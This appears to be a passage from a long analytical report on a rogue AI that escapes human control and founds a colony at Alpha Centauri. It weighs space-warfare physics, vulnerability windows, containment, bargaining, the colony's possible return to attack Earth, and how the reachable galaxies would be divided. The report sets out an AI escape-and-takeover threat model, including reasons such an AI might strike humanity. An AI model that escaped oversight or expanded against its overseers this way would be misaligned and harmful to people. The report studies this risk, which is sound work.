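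*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, points out this error but overcorrects. Using the same formula, it puts the necessary width at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> metres, at least a thousand times too large. The correct width, about 10<sup>11</sup> metres, would fit inside a Dyson swarm as far from its star as the Earth is from the Sun. The weapon is therefore possible in principle, but only for builders who can keep lasers on opposite sides of a star in step. Each star could fire its own beam on a schedule agreed long before, so the critique's other objection, that nobody could synchronise lasers across a galaxy during a battle, doesn't apply.

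The delay protects the defender. An attacker in Andromeda sees a target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can still hit stars and planets, because they move predictably enough, but a habitat with an engine can change course. If it changes its velocity by 100 metres a second just after the attacker's last view of it, it could be anywhere within about 1.7 light-years of its expected position when the beam arrives. If the attacker spread all 10<sup>35</sup> watts over that region, the light would be a tenth as strong as sunlight on Earth.

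Millidge therefore advises a cautious civilisation to draw the hydrogen out of its stars and live in billions of fusion-powered habitats on random orbits, rather than depend on planets and Dyson swarms. Attacking it would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". The critique objects, correctly, that scattered habitats give off as much heat as concentrated ones. But an attacker could learn from that heat only that the habitats exist, not where each will be five million years later.

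### Missiles

Relativistic kill vehicles avoid the aiming problem because they can steer. As Millidge describes them, they would survey the enemy galaxy during the last ten thousand to a hundred thousand years of their flight, choose their targets, and split into many smaller warheads. But they travel slower than light. One sent from Andromeda at 90 per cent of *c* would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, so a defender who noticed the launch would have plenty of time to prepare.

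Millidge's defender only has to push the missile slightly off course, but the critique argues that this would take more energy than he suggests. In its example, a million-tonne missile is one light-hour away and approaching at 90 per cent of *c*. To shift it 100 kilometres before it arrives, the defender must give it a sideways speed of 25 metres a second, which the critique estimates would take 10<sup>20</sup> joules, about two months of the world's energy supply. Even by that estimate, the defender uses only about a millionth of the 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules of kinetic energy that the attacker gave the missile.

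Blinding the missile so that it can't steer back works much less well against a planet or a factory on a known orbit, because the target's position can be calculated in advance.

### Ships that have to stop

Lasers and missiles can destroy a colony, but replacing it requires ships that can stop there, and braking reveals them to the defender. In the war Millidge describes, the fleet would point its exhaust at the defender for thousands of years as it slowed. One objection in the critique is that a magnetic sail can brake without fuel, but the sail would also reveal the fleet.

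Invading ships would arrive in a galaxy where the defender had long since claimed the easy resources, and their reinforcements would be millions of years away. Millidge thinks an invasion would make sense only late in the war, once bombardment had broken the defender's sensors. The invaders would probably be small von Neumann probes that would hide among the wreckage, copy themselves, and build lasers inside the defender's galaxy, where the delay in aiming them is at most thousands of years.

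A prepared defender would watch its whole territory for signs of such growth. The rogue AI's first probe has an easier task than Millidge's invaders because it lands in a system that nobody is watching.

### The same weapons at four light-years

Perhaps the most useful objection in *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* is that Millidge assumed two equal sides, when most opponents would be unequal. Millidge accepts part of this. He expects a first strike to destroy a young or careless civilisation much more easily than a mature one, and he expects defenders to have only a small advantage in wars between neighbouring stars. A new colony at Alpha Centauri would be both young and close to its enemies.

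At that distance, the aiming delay falls from five million years to 8.74 years. A habitat that changed its speed by the same 100 metres a second could be at most about 28 million kilometres from its expected position. If a complete Dyson swarm turned all the Sun's light into a beam covering that region, the beam would be nearly 120 times as strong as sunlight on Earth. A dark metal sheet facing it would reach about 800 °C, hot enough to melt aluminium, so the change in speed would not protect the habitat, even though it would be enough against an entire galaxy's lasers at the longer distance.

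The colony could protect itself better by spreading out. A beam wide enough to cover everything within twice the Earth–Sun distance of the colony's star would be no stronger than ordinary sunlight, so the attacker would have to burn one area at a time.

A seed that has only just landed can't dodge or spread out, because its factory sits on the rock it is mining. An attacker could strike it without a Dyson swarm. An array 17,000 kilometres wide could light a spot three kilometres in radius at Alpha Centauri, and making that spot 100 times as bright as sunlight would take about a fifth of the world's present energy supply. A missile would take far less energy. One kilogram at 90 per cent of *c* carries as much as a 28-megaton bomb, which the world's energy supply provides in less than two hours. Building the array or the launcher would be harder than supplying the energy, since both are far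 beyond anything people can make today.

The colony would also have much less warning. A missile at 90 per cent of *c* would reach Alpha Centauri less than six months after the light from its launch. In the last hour or so before impact, a colony without distant outposts would be worse off than the critique's example suggests. A missile one light-hour away takes 4,000 seconds to arrive, but the colony sees it there only after 3,600 seconds. If the colony fires a laser at once, the beam meets the missile about 210 seconds before impact, so the push has to be about 19 times as strong as one applied when the missile was a light-hour away.

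This suggests that an attacker could wreck a new colony fairly easily, but removing it completely would be harder because one surviving seed could start again. Millidge advises defenders to keep cold, inactive backups on obscure orbits, and a rogue AI could do the same with seeds of a few grams or kilograms. No telescope near the Earth could find a switched-off seed buried in an asteroid at Alpha Centauri. The attacker would also wait 4.37 years to see whether a strike had worked, and the survivors could rebuild during that time. The attacker would therefore probably have to follow the bombardment with a force that stays in the system. That force's visible braking would matter less, because the defender would have few weapons left.

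### How long a colony stays weak

The colony is in danger until it can hold off whatever its enemies can send. JordanStone guessed that this would take about 20 years. We can check that guess by combining two estimates from earlier sections. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a colony multiplies its solar collectors by about 670 every five years. JordanStone thinks that a defender with a Dyson swarm would need only a fifth of its energy to hold off an equally powerful attacker. If the same ratio held for younger colonies, which is a generous assumption, a colony would be safe once it had a fifth of the attacker's power.

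Year 0 in the table is when the colony has its first square kilometre of solar panels at Alpha Centauri, and negative years are before that.

| Attacker's power supply | Colony becomes safe | Last chance to send a missile at 90% of *c* | Date of the light the senders see then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world's present supply | 5.5 | 0.6 | −3.7 |
| A millionth of a full Dyson swarm | 18 | 13 | 8 |
| A full Dyson swarm | 28 | 23 | 19 |

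In the top row, people would have to fire before they could see any panels. With a full Dyson swarm, they could watch the first 19 years of the colony's growth and still act in time. A much stronger attacker gains little time, because the colony grows exponentially. For the same reason, the colony would be safe only one year earlier if it needed a twentieth of the attacker's power instead of a fifth.

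The seed's growth before the first square kilometre adds five to 27 years, depending on how fast it doubles. Slower growth later would add more. If each cycle took 50 years instead of five, a colony facing a full Dyson swarm would be weak for about 280 years. Freitas's probe would still be building its first factory at the end of that time. Stone's 20 years is therefore near the short end of the range.

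An attacker that stays in its home system won't keep its advantage. Alpha Centauri's two brightest stars together give off about twice as much light as the Sun, so a colony that enclosed both would have more energy than a civilisation with only the Sun. By Stone's ratio, the colony could hold off an attacker with the output of ten Suns. If a defender needs only a twentieth of the attacker's output, it could hold off one with the output of 40. A civilisation with thousands of stars might still win, provided it was willing to use that much energy and the colony had not spread too.

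### Whether attackers win in the end

Millidge's conclusion depends on what weapons are possible, and some people expect better technology to favour the attacker. In his 2025 essay, JordanStone argued that a country takes thousands of years to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy it within an hour. He expected destructive power to stay ahead as technology reached its limits. He could not think of any defence against a self-replicating probe that studies its target's defences and redesigns itself to beat them.

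Stone's main example was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and if something shifted a small region into a more stable one, the change would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. Nobody would see it coming, and no known defence would work. Stone gave a 50 per cent chance that this is possible. Finnveden replied that this figure came from a survey of experts on whether vacuum decay could happen in principle, and that they thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it.

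Vacuum decay would be useless for taking back a colony, though, because it would destroy the stars the attacker was trying to recover, along with everything else. If somebody set it off at Alpha Centauri, it would reach the Earth 4.37 years later. It might still appeal to someone who wanted everything destroyed.

Finnveden's main reply about weapons that a survivor might want to use was that moving targets are hard to hit. The figures above support him in a war between galaxies, but only partly in a war between neighbouring stars, where a strong enough beam can cover the region a habitat might have reached. Stone similarly thought that star systems might favour defenders until a civilisation could use its star's whole output, and attackers after that. He has since come to expect defence to win, but he still worries about probes released into uninhabited space because they could grow before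 anyone confronted them, as a rogue colony could.

Carlsmith is wary of confidence on either side. In his 2025 talk, he said that people often tell him they are sure space warfare favours defence, and that their certainty surprises him. He did not define "defence-dominant", but a commenter on the talk took it to mean that whoever reaches some resources first can, with little effort, keep them from others who want them. The commenter thought it about 80 per cent likely that space is defence-dominant in this sense.

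The definition leaves out vacuum decay, since nobody gains resources by it. It also counts what a defender gives up to stay safe. The commenter pointed out a serious difficulty, which is that the most efficient large structures in space may be too big to move out of the way. An owner who gives them up for safety loses that efficiency even if no attack ever comes. The rogue colony would face this choice as soon as it had something to protect. A Dyson swarm would help it grow quickly, but the swarm has to stay around its star, so an enemy would always know where to aim.

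In *Colder wars*, Branwen (2009) takes a bleaker view of conflict between individual star systems. He argues that it would be worse than the Cold War because fortifications don't help, attacks can come from many directions, and incoming objects are hard to see. A country on Earth can lose territory and regroup, but a system that loses its only industry in one strike can't. He also doubts that the victim could retaliate, or even identify the attacker.

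Branwen's argument applies well to a young colony but less well to a mature one, which could scatter its industry and keep weapons in reserve. It also assumes that the two sides fear each other enough to strike. The philosopher Phil Torres has argued that settlements in space would live in such fear, with no common power to keep the peace. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls Torres's picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that such arguments could delay settlement. Whichever is right about human settlers, people would have more reason to fear a colony whose AI had already escaped their control.

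### Surrounding, watching and bargaining

People might not need to conquer the colony if they could stop it from spreading, for example by settling the surrounding stars first. A rogue probe that goes to Alpha Centauri has to stop there before its descendants continue to other stars. People have the advantage that they can fly straight from the Sun to those stars, and the direct route is never longer than the one through Alpha Centauri.

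Suppose both sides' probes travel at the same speed, and the colony needs *G* years after landing before it launches its own. If people launch *H* years after the original rogue probe, they reach every other star first whenever

*H* < *G*

If the colony needed 20 years, people could therefore leave up to 20 years after the rogue AI and still reach every star except Alpha Centauri first. With Freitas's probe, they would have about a thousand years. Their new settlements would need time to grow too, but any lead in arrival would give them an equal lead in growth.

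Encircling the colony would be difficult because there are so many stars around it. At Kowald's average spacing of five light-years, about 4,200 stars lie within 50 light-years of the colony and 33,500 within 100. The colony could also send probes past the settled region, and if they were small and cold, they would be hard to spot on the way. Encirclement would work best if people kept expanding outwards as quickly as the colony could.

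They would also need to watch the colony. By the same diffraction formula that applies to lasers, an array of telescopes 25,000 kilometres across could pick out objects one kilometre wide at Alpha Centauri in visible light. That should be enough to track the growth of large factories and solar collectors, though the pictures would be 4.37 years old. An outpost a tenth of a light-year from the colony could reduce the delay to about five weeks, if the colony allowed it.

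Wiblin suggests that negotiation or trade might achieve the same result as a war with smaller losses. Millidge had deliberately left diplomacy out of his analysis. Suppose, for example, that the colony holds ten stars. In a war, people have a 30 per cent chance of taking all ten and would otherwise take none. Fighting would lose them the equivalent of two stars and lose the colony the equivalent of one. On average, people would come out one star ahead and the colony would be left with six. Any deal that gives people more than one star but fewer than four would therefore leave both sides better off than a war.

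The room for agreement, three stars in this example, equals the value that the war would use up or destroy on both sides. Long sieges across interstellar space would take a great deal of resources, so there should usually be some deal that both sides prefer. Carlsmith's "locusts" are an exception, because they may value weapons for their own sake. An arms race would take nothing they care about, so they would have little reason to accept an offer to end it. A paperclip maximiser would be easier to bargain with, since every factory that makes weapons could be making paperclips.

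A deal would be harder to keep than to reach. One exchange of messages with Alpha Centauri takes 8.74 years, and at the growth rate in the table, the colony could become tens of thousands of times more powerful while it waited for a reply. An agreement that suited a weak colony might not suit it ten years later, and people have no obvious way to make it keep its word. That gives them a reason to attack while they can, even if both sides would prefer peace. The colony could try to reassure them by accepting inspectors or by putting its industry within reach of their weapons, but it would then have to trust them not to attack.

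### Parrack's dilemma

Containing a colony does not stop what happens inside it. Parrack worries that easy defence would also protect a cruel colony, and imagines a civilisation that decides to fight a just war against eternal torture, launches its ships, and finds that it can do nothing. But if attackers have the advantage instead, people can stop a colony that is torturing billions of minds, but they can also be destroyed by someone else.

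Parrack's third possibility is that mature civilisations tend to become good because goodness helps them compete. He thinks this is unlikely. If they don't, he concludes, settlements need some form of government strong enough to prevent atrocities without becoming a tyranny. He sketches one in which powerful machines enforce a few basic limits but have very little freedom to do anything else.

Other readers suggested similar arrangements. The philosopher Toby Ord has long thought that humanity would want to bind its settlements to a common constitution forbidding attacks, the weapons for them and improper seizures of territory. Another commenter proposed sending AI monitors with settlers to enforce the law. Stone suggested carefully observing every inhabited system and alerting its neighbours to any horror, so that none could last for thousands of years, though he accepted that this might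 lead to wars.

These proposals work by setting rules before anyone leaves. A rogue AI has left without agreeing to them and is unlikely to have brought a monitor. People could use the proposals to govern their own settlements around the colony, but not the colony itself.

Defence may be hard for a new colony and easy for an old one, although Parrack treats it as simply one or the other. People could then stop a terrible colony early on, and mature civilisations could still feel safe from one another. This is only a partial solution, because every new human settlement would also be vulnerable at first, and people would have to judge the colony before they knew much about it. With an array of telescopes, they might see its mines and solar collectors, but they couldn't tell whether the computers those collectors powered were running anything that could suffer.

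## Would the probes come back to threaten Earth?

The colony might threaten Earth even if people leave it alone. The Sun is Alpha Centauri's nearest neighbour, apart from a pair of brown dwarfs, which are too small to shine as ordinary stars do. A rogue AI that simply spread outwards from Alpha Centauri would therefore reach the solar system early in its expansion.

### The earliest date for a return

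Adding up the earlier figures gives a rough date for a return. The probe flies out, the colony grows for 31 years, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, and its own craft fly back. This takes about 49 years at half the speed of light and 119 years at a tenth. The growth time is the least certain part, so the table gives results for different values. The last column assumes that the probe travels out slowly but the colony sends back much faster craft.

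| Growth at Alpha Centauri | Out and back at 50% of *c* | Out and back at 10% of *c* | Out at 10%, back at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 21 years | 91 years | 53 years |
| 31 years | 49 years | 119 years | 80 years |
| 60 years | 77 years | 147 years | 109 years |
| 300 years | 317 years | 387 years | 349 years |
| 1,000 years | 1,017 years | 1,087 years | 1,049 years |

The commenter's figure for matching the mass of Mercury with monthly doubling is four years. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives 60 years as the upper limit for building a full Dyson swarm, though its author calls this a subjective opinion. The last two rows use 50-year building cycles and Freitas's factory. The 31-year figure excludes the seed's early growth.

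The colony could attack long before it finished a swarm. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, ten years after the first panels it would have enough power to accelerate a one-tonne missile to 90 per cent of *c* every two days, assuming its launcher wasted half the energy. After 15 years, a laser using half the colony's power could roughly triple the light falling on the Earth. Diffraction would allow an array eight kilometres wide to keep the beam within the Earth's disc, but a real array would have to be far larger to avoid melting. If the probe flew out at half the speed of light, the beam could reach the Earth 28 years after the probe's launch.

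Returning by radio would be even simpler, since Earth has plenty of receivers and computers. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* suggests that fanatics would find it easier to spread their beliefs by radio or self-reproducing software than by war, but also predicts that defences against these methods will improve. People who knew where the colony was could refuse to run anything received from that direction.

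### How much warning Earth would get

A missile at 90 per cent of *c* takes 4.86 years to fly from Alpha Centauri, and the light from its launch takes 4.37. If people saw the launch, they would have the difference, about 177 days, to respond. If they first noticed the missile on its way in, at a distance *d*, they would have

*d* × (1/*v* − 1/*c*)

where *v* is the missile's speed. The table compares a launch that people see with a missile that they first notice at 20 times the Earth–Sun distance.

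| Speed of the weapon | Warning if people see the launch | Warning if they first notice it on the way in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of *c* | 39 years | 25 hours |
| 50% of *c* | 4.4 years | 2.8 hours |
| 90% of *c* | 177 days | 18 minutes |
| 99% of *c* | 16 days | 100 seconds |
| Speed of light (laser) | None | None |

Detecting a probe 20 Earth–Sun distances away is a generous assumption. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, estimated that a telescope like Hubble might detect the heat of a large ship like Daedalus from 10 to 20 Earth–Sun distances away. At 12 per cent of *c*, that would give 12 to 24 hours' warning of an impact of about 145 gigatons. Korhonen adds that a ship built as a weapon would probably be harder to see.

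Astronomers design asteroid surveys for much slower objects. *3.5-meter Segmented-Mirror Robotic Space Telescope Mission White Paper IV. Key Scientific Mission* (2026) calculates that, in the best conditions, its proposed telescope could detect a ten-metre object at up to 0.4 times the Earth–Sun distance. That gives 35 days' warning of an asteroid moving at 20 kilometres a second, but only 22 seconds' warning of a missile at 90 per cent of *c*. The telescope can't look close to the Sun, so some asteroids could arrive with no warning. Alpha Centauri is easier to watch because it never comes within about 40 degrees of the Sun in the sky.

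The physics of near-light-speed travel could also help observers detect a probe. *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers* (2012) proposes looking for starlight reflected from very fast ships, and finds that every relativistic effect makes a ship brighter if it is heading towards Earth. Sunlight reflected from a missile approaching at 90 per cent of *c* would return at 19 times its original frequency, which would shift visible light into the extreme ultraviolet. In *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015) suggest that objects even closer to the speed of light might be detectable because they scatter the cosmic microwave background.

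The launch may be the easiest part of an attack to see, because a laser at Alpha Centauri pushing a missile towards Earth would also send stray light towards Earth. A coilgun would avoid this, so an attacker who wanted surprise would probably use one, or use the laser itself as the weapon.

### A planet cannot dodge

An attacker at Alpha Centauri would see the Earth as it was 4.37 years earlier and would have to aim for where it will be when the weapon arrives. Astronomers can already predict the Earth's position that far ahead much more precisely than the attacker would need. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Millidge therefore wants part of humanity to move away from planets soon. He was worried about hostile aliens, but a rogue colony would be much closer and would know exactly where people live.

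Korhonen calculates that each tonne of a spacecraft at half the speed of light carries 3.3 gigatons of kinetic energy, about half the yield of the world's nuclear arsenal. At 90 per cent of *c*, the same formula gives 28 gigatons. A one-tonne missile could devastate a region, but it wouldn't kill everybody. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs released roughly 100,000 gigatons, and matching that would take about 3,600 tonnes at 90 per cent of *c*. By its fifteenth year, the colony in Armstrong and Sandberg's model could supply that energy in less than two weeks.

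Defenders could try to hit the missile on the way. *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022), a study of defence against asteroids and comets, shows how badly a slow interceptor does against a fast target. If an interceptor at speed *u* leaves when the missile is a time *t* from impact, the two meet

*t* / (1 + *v*/*u*)

before impact. An interceptor as fast as Voyager 1 that left 177 days ahead would meet the missile only 16 minutes before it struck. One travelling at a tenth of *c* would meet it almost 18 days before, and a sideways push of about four metres a second would then be enough to make it miss the Earth.

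Sixteen minutes may still be enough if the interceptor hits. If the remains of a one-tonne missile flew apart at 100 kilometres a second for 16 minutes, less than 1 per cent of them would hit the Earth. Branwen objects that shattering a billion tonnes of ice leaves a billion tonnes still on its way. That is a good objection for a moon or a large comet, but a one-tonne missile would be much easier to scatter. A large number of missiles would be a harder problem. Defenders with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 100 missiles would have only a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all.

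Sensors further out would add little warning, because a missile travelling at 90 per cent of *c* would arrive soon after any message about it. An outpost as far away as Voyager 1 would add only 2 hours and 40 minutes, and one day's warning would require an outpost nine light-days away. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* proposes surrounding the whole system with a field of debris that would flash when a missile or beam hit it and absorb the first part of an attack. The paper describes this as a standing cost, like an army's.

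Spreading out protects people better than shielding one planet. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg says that distance makes people safer because it gives them time to move, whereas everything in Earth orbit is dangerously close together. If people had 20 hidden settlements, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one survived.

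However, one large hole in a sealed habitat could kill thousands of people, according to the astrobiologist Charles Cockell, cited by Nautilus. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* says that an attacker could also spray radiation across a wide area and give everyone there cancer, which wouldn't work on a Dyson swarm run by machines. It concludes that AI has a huge advantage over biological beings in space. Much of the case for easy defence assumes that the defenders are machines too.

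People may also not spread beyond Earth in time. Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly have backups on random orbits within 1,000 years, and Korhonen expects a first permanent foothold in space within 100 to 200. Several of the return dates in the first table are earlier than either. Torres, as summarised in Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), thinks that the longer people delay settling space, the better. But if a rogue colony already existed, waiting would keep everyone on a single target while the colony grew.

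### Reasons to come back

The colony might attack to prevent people from building another AI. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a humanity that has just produced one superintelligence could produce a second, which might be a real problem for the first. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends this to an AI that wants only one solar system or one galaxy, since it may still see people as a source of future rivals. Distance makes this threat worse for the colony in one respect, because news of a new AI would take 4.37 years to arrive.

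The colony might also expect people to strike first, since it is easiest to destroy while it is young. Korhonen compares this fear to that of the early Cold War. In 1954 an American military study group suggested that the United States deliberately bring about a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious threat. By the same reasoning, a colony might decide to attack as soon as it could, whatever people on Earth intended.

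The Sun's energy could also draw the probes back. It would give a colony that had only Alpha Centauri's two bright stars about half as much energy again, and collecting it could kill people without the colony's craft targeting them. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* explains that a Dyson swarm, a mass of solar collectors around the Sun, would block the Earth's sunlight unless its builder deliberately left a gap. The gap would have to follow the Earth around its orbit, and heat from the surrounding collectors could still make the planet lethally hot.

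Leaving the gap would take only 0.000000045 per cent of the swarm's energy, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He compares this to asking a man with 170 billion dollars for 77 dollars, and expects him to refuse. The AI would need some reason to give up even that little energy.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that an AI in control of the Earth could spare people using less than a billionth of its eventual resources. It gives about a 70 per cent chance that the AI would have some small motive to do so and that this motive would be enough. A commenter put the chance of the AI caring at all at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Both probabilities are guesses about an AI that already rules the Earth. They suggest that a colony with a slight preference for leaving people alone might act on it if people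 posed no threat, but that preference wouldn't outweigh a fear of rivals.

### Reasons to stay away

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* argues that interstellar plunder makes little sense. Even if 99 per cent of the Galaxy were settled, billions of undefended stars would remain, and desperate defenders could destroy everything the attacker wanted except the star. The paper makes an exception for a huge technological imbalance, which it considers nearly impossible between human factions. Such an imbalance could easily exist, however, between a rogue AI's colony and people without advanced AI.

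*Can the AI be satisfied* also responds to the argument about empty stars, arguing that an AI doesn't have to choose between them and the Sun. People have plenty of land and still destroy chimpanzee habitat. But a defended star takes more effort to settle than an empty one, so an AI that only wanted resources would do better to settle the empty stars first. It would still want the Sun eventually, but it might come much later than the first table suggests. If it feared a rival, it would come back early, before the rival could grow.

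Retaliation might deter it. In Korhonen's model, an attacker escapes punishment only if it finds all the important targets, hits them hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to strike back, and has no third party to fear. The chance of punishment is therefore

*P* = 1 − (*P*<sub>identified</sub> × *P*<sub>hit</sub> × *P*<sub>destroyed</sub> × *P*<sub>no third party</sub>)

An attacker who is 95 per cent sure of each of the four conditions for escaping punishment still faces an 18.5 per cent chance of being punished, or 34 per cent if only 90 per cent sure of each. Korhonen guesses that an expected loss of 1 to 10 per cent of everything the attacker has would be enough to deter an attack. He says this argument applies to a home world and its colonies as well as to aliens.

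This model would fit poorly if everyone lived on Earth. A colony could be 99 per cent sure of each step in an attack (finding people, hitting them and destroying their weapons) and have no third party to fear, so its risk of retaliation would be only about 3 per cent. Retaliation might not hurt it much either, if it had hidden backup seeds. Dispersed human settlements with their own weapons would raise both the risk and the damage. Korhonen also warns attackers that survivors could grow from 5,000 people to seven billion in just over 700 years at 1 per cent a year. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years, so the attacker would have longer to return and finish the attack.

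An attacker could try to hide who was responsible by sending comets at a planet from its own outer solar system, as Branwen suggests. Ours has tens of thousands of bodies there more than 100 kilometres wide. A rogue AI could do this with a seed it had left behind, without going to Alpha Centauri. But a comet falling from 40 times the Earth–Sun distance takes about 45 years to arrive. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* notes that such slow weapons lose surprise if the defenders keep a good watch, and that defenders can push the object anywhere except towards the target.

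Some AIs would return to Earth no matter how many resources it took. Sandberg imagines a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering and tries to take resources away from any neighbour that causes it. An AI with that aim would have a reason to attack people because of how they or their animals live, even if Earth were distant and posed no threat.

### Who would be on Earth by then

If the rogue AI has won on Earth, its colony has no enemy there to attack. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Any survivors would already be at the AI's mercy, so the arrival of its copies would change little for them unless the copies had become rivals. If nobody had survived, returning probes could still destroy the rest of life on Earth.

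People are most exposed if they defeat the AI by giving up advanced AI altogether. If the world's energy supply then grew by 2 per cent a year, after 49 years it would be only 2.6 times as large as now, while the colony could have a full Dyson swarm. The AI might not consider such people dangerous, but if it did, or if it wanted the Sun, they would have no way to stop it.

An aligned AI on Earth would have a large advantage because it could start building at once, while a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 8.74 years to arrive. At the growth rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's model, an industry with that head start would be almost 90,000 times as powerful as the colony until it ran out of sunlight to collect. If defence takes only a fifth of the attacker's power, the defenders could wait about ten years after the launch to start building and still be safe. They could wait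 about 45 years if the probe travelled at a tenth of the speed of light.

For an AI that wants to keep what it has, a well-defended solar system would be a bad target when so many other stars are empty. A hostile AI that didn't care about surviving, like the one JordanStone described in 2025, might attack anyway. The probes' return is a serious threat mainly if people are still concentrated on Earth, with no space industry or AI able to defend them, when a fast-growing colony comes to fear them or want the Sun.

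## How much of the reachable universe would be lost?

Even if the colony never attacked Earth, it could take stars and galaxies that people would otherwise have settled. It could take at most everything within reach, which is far less than astronomers can see because space is expanding.

### Why most galaxies are already out of reach

Gravity holds the Milky Way together with 54 other galaxies in the Local Group. Galaxies outside the group are moving away as space expands, which *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) compares to marks on a stretching rubber band. In the standard theory, the expansion speeds up until distances double about every 12 billion years. Light that left today would travel for ever, but it would pass galaxies less and less often as the gaps ahead of it grew.

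To add up the ray's progress, let *a*(*t*) be the scale of space at time *t*, with today's scale equal to 1. In a short time d*t*, light covers a distance *c* d*t*, which is *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*) on a map that shows the galaxies as far apart as they are now. The total is

*R* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*) ≈ 16.5 billion light-years,

where the sum runs from today into the infinite future. Nothing that leaves now can ever reach a galaxy that is currently farther away than that. The physicist Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, gets almost the same limit, 16.6 billion light-years. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe.

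A craft that maintains a constant fraction of *c* covers that fraction of the distance light could cover, so the number of galaxies it can reach grows with the cube of its speed. At 10 per cent of *c*, it could reach about 20 million galaxies, only a thousandth of the number light could reach.

### Two ways to count the galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how many galaxies their three probe designs could reach. The table compares their counts with what Ord's figures imply for the same speeds.

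| Speed | Armstrong and Sandberg's limit | Their count | Limit from Ord's figures | Count from Ord's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of *c* | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 8.3 billion light-years | 2.5 billion |
| 80% of *c* | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 13.2 billion light-years | 10 billion |
| 99% of *c* | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 billion | 16.3 billion light-years | 19 billion |

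The counts differ by a factor of more than 20 at the lowest speed, mainly because Armstrong and Sandberg's probes accelerate once and then coast. As space expands, a coasting craft slows down relative to the galaxies it passes. Ord's figures are for craft that maintain their speed, for example by stopping to launch again. Sandberg later reported that stopping once every billion years would extend the reach of a probe travelling at 50 per cent of *c* by 86 per cent. That alone would raise the count from 116 million to about 750 million.

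Most of the remaining difference comes from different estimates of the number of galaxies in a given volume. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe, while Ord estimates 400 billion, including fainter ones.

Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts apply to a single mass launch from one star. A colony whose descendants launched again from each galaxy they settled could go farther, so Ord's figures are a better guide to how much it could take.

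Ord calculates that even light needs about 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within its range, and 100 billion to reach 99 per cent of them. A comparatively short delay in setting out would lose very few of them. About three galaxies a year slip out of reach, but Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that what matters is the relative loss, about one part in five billion a year. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, assuming that nobody else is trying to settle them.

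### Dividing the sky between Earth and the colony

A simple model, original to this report, shows how much people could lose by delaying if they had a rival. In the model, a rogue colony at distance *D* from Earth starts sending craft to other galaxies a time *t* after people do. Both sides' craft travel at speed *v*, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it.

The target galaxy is so far away that the paths from Earth and from the colony are almost parallel. If the galaxy's direction makes an angle θ with the colony's, the colony is closer to it by *D* cos θ. Its craft therefore save *D* cos θ / *v* in flight time, and they arrive first if this is more than *t*, which means

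cos θ > *vt* / *D*

On a sphere, the proportion of directions for which cos θ is greater than some number *k* is (1 − *k*) / 2. The colony therefore gets there first in a fraction

*F* = (1 − *vt*/*D*) / 2

of all distant directions. If the formula gives less than 0, the colony gets none of them, and if it gives more than 1, the colony gets them all. If both sides start together, each gets half the sky. The expansion of space doesn't change the shares, because it affects both sides' craft equally.

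Suppose the rogue probe flies to Alpha Centauri at half the speed of light and the colony there grows for 31 years before launching more probes. The colony would be ready to launch them about 40 years after the original launch, or about 75 years if the first probe flew at a tenth of the speed of light.

| When people start, in years after the rogue launch | Directions lost at 50% of *c* | Directions lost at 10% of *c* |
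|---|---|---|
| 31 | None | None |
| 35 | 21% | 4% |
| 40 | 50% | 10% |
| 45 | 79% | 16% |
| 49 | All | 20% |
| 75 | All | 50% |
| 119 | All | All |

People lose nothing if they start within 31 years, because their craft pass Alpha Centauri before the colony has launched any of its own. After that, the loss grows the longer they wait, and it is total if the colony's craft pass the Sun before people start. The loss begins at the same time whatever the speed, but grows more slowly at lower speeds.

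Within this period, people with craft that travel at half the speed of light lose almost 6 per cent of the directions for each year they delay, or about 140 million galaxies a year using Ord's figures. Cosmic expansion alone would put only about one galaxy every two years beyond the reach of such craft. Ord's case for patience would therefore fail badly if a rival colony were nearly ready to launch.

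The same division applies to most of the Milky Way, since nearly all of its stars are much farther away than Alpha Centauri. If people start 49 years after the rogue launch, the rogue probes would reach the rest of the Galaxy first too.

### A small difference in speed beats a long head start

These shares depend on both sides' craft travelling at exactly the same speed. At half the speed of light, being closer to a galaxy saves the colony at most 8.7 years. The flight to Andromeda takes five million years, so people could make up that difference by flying only two parts in a million faster.

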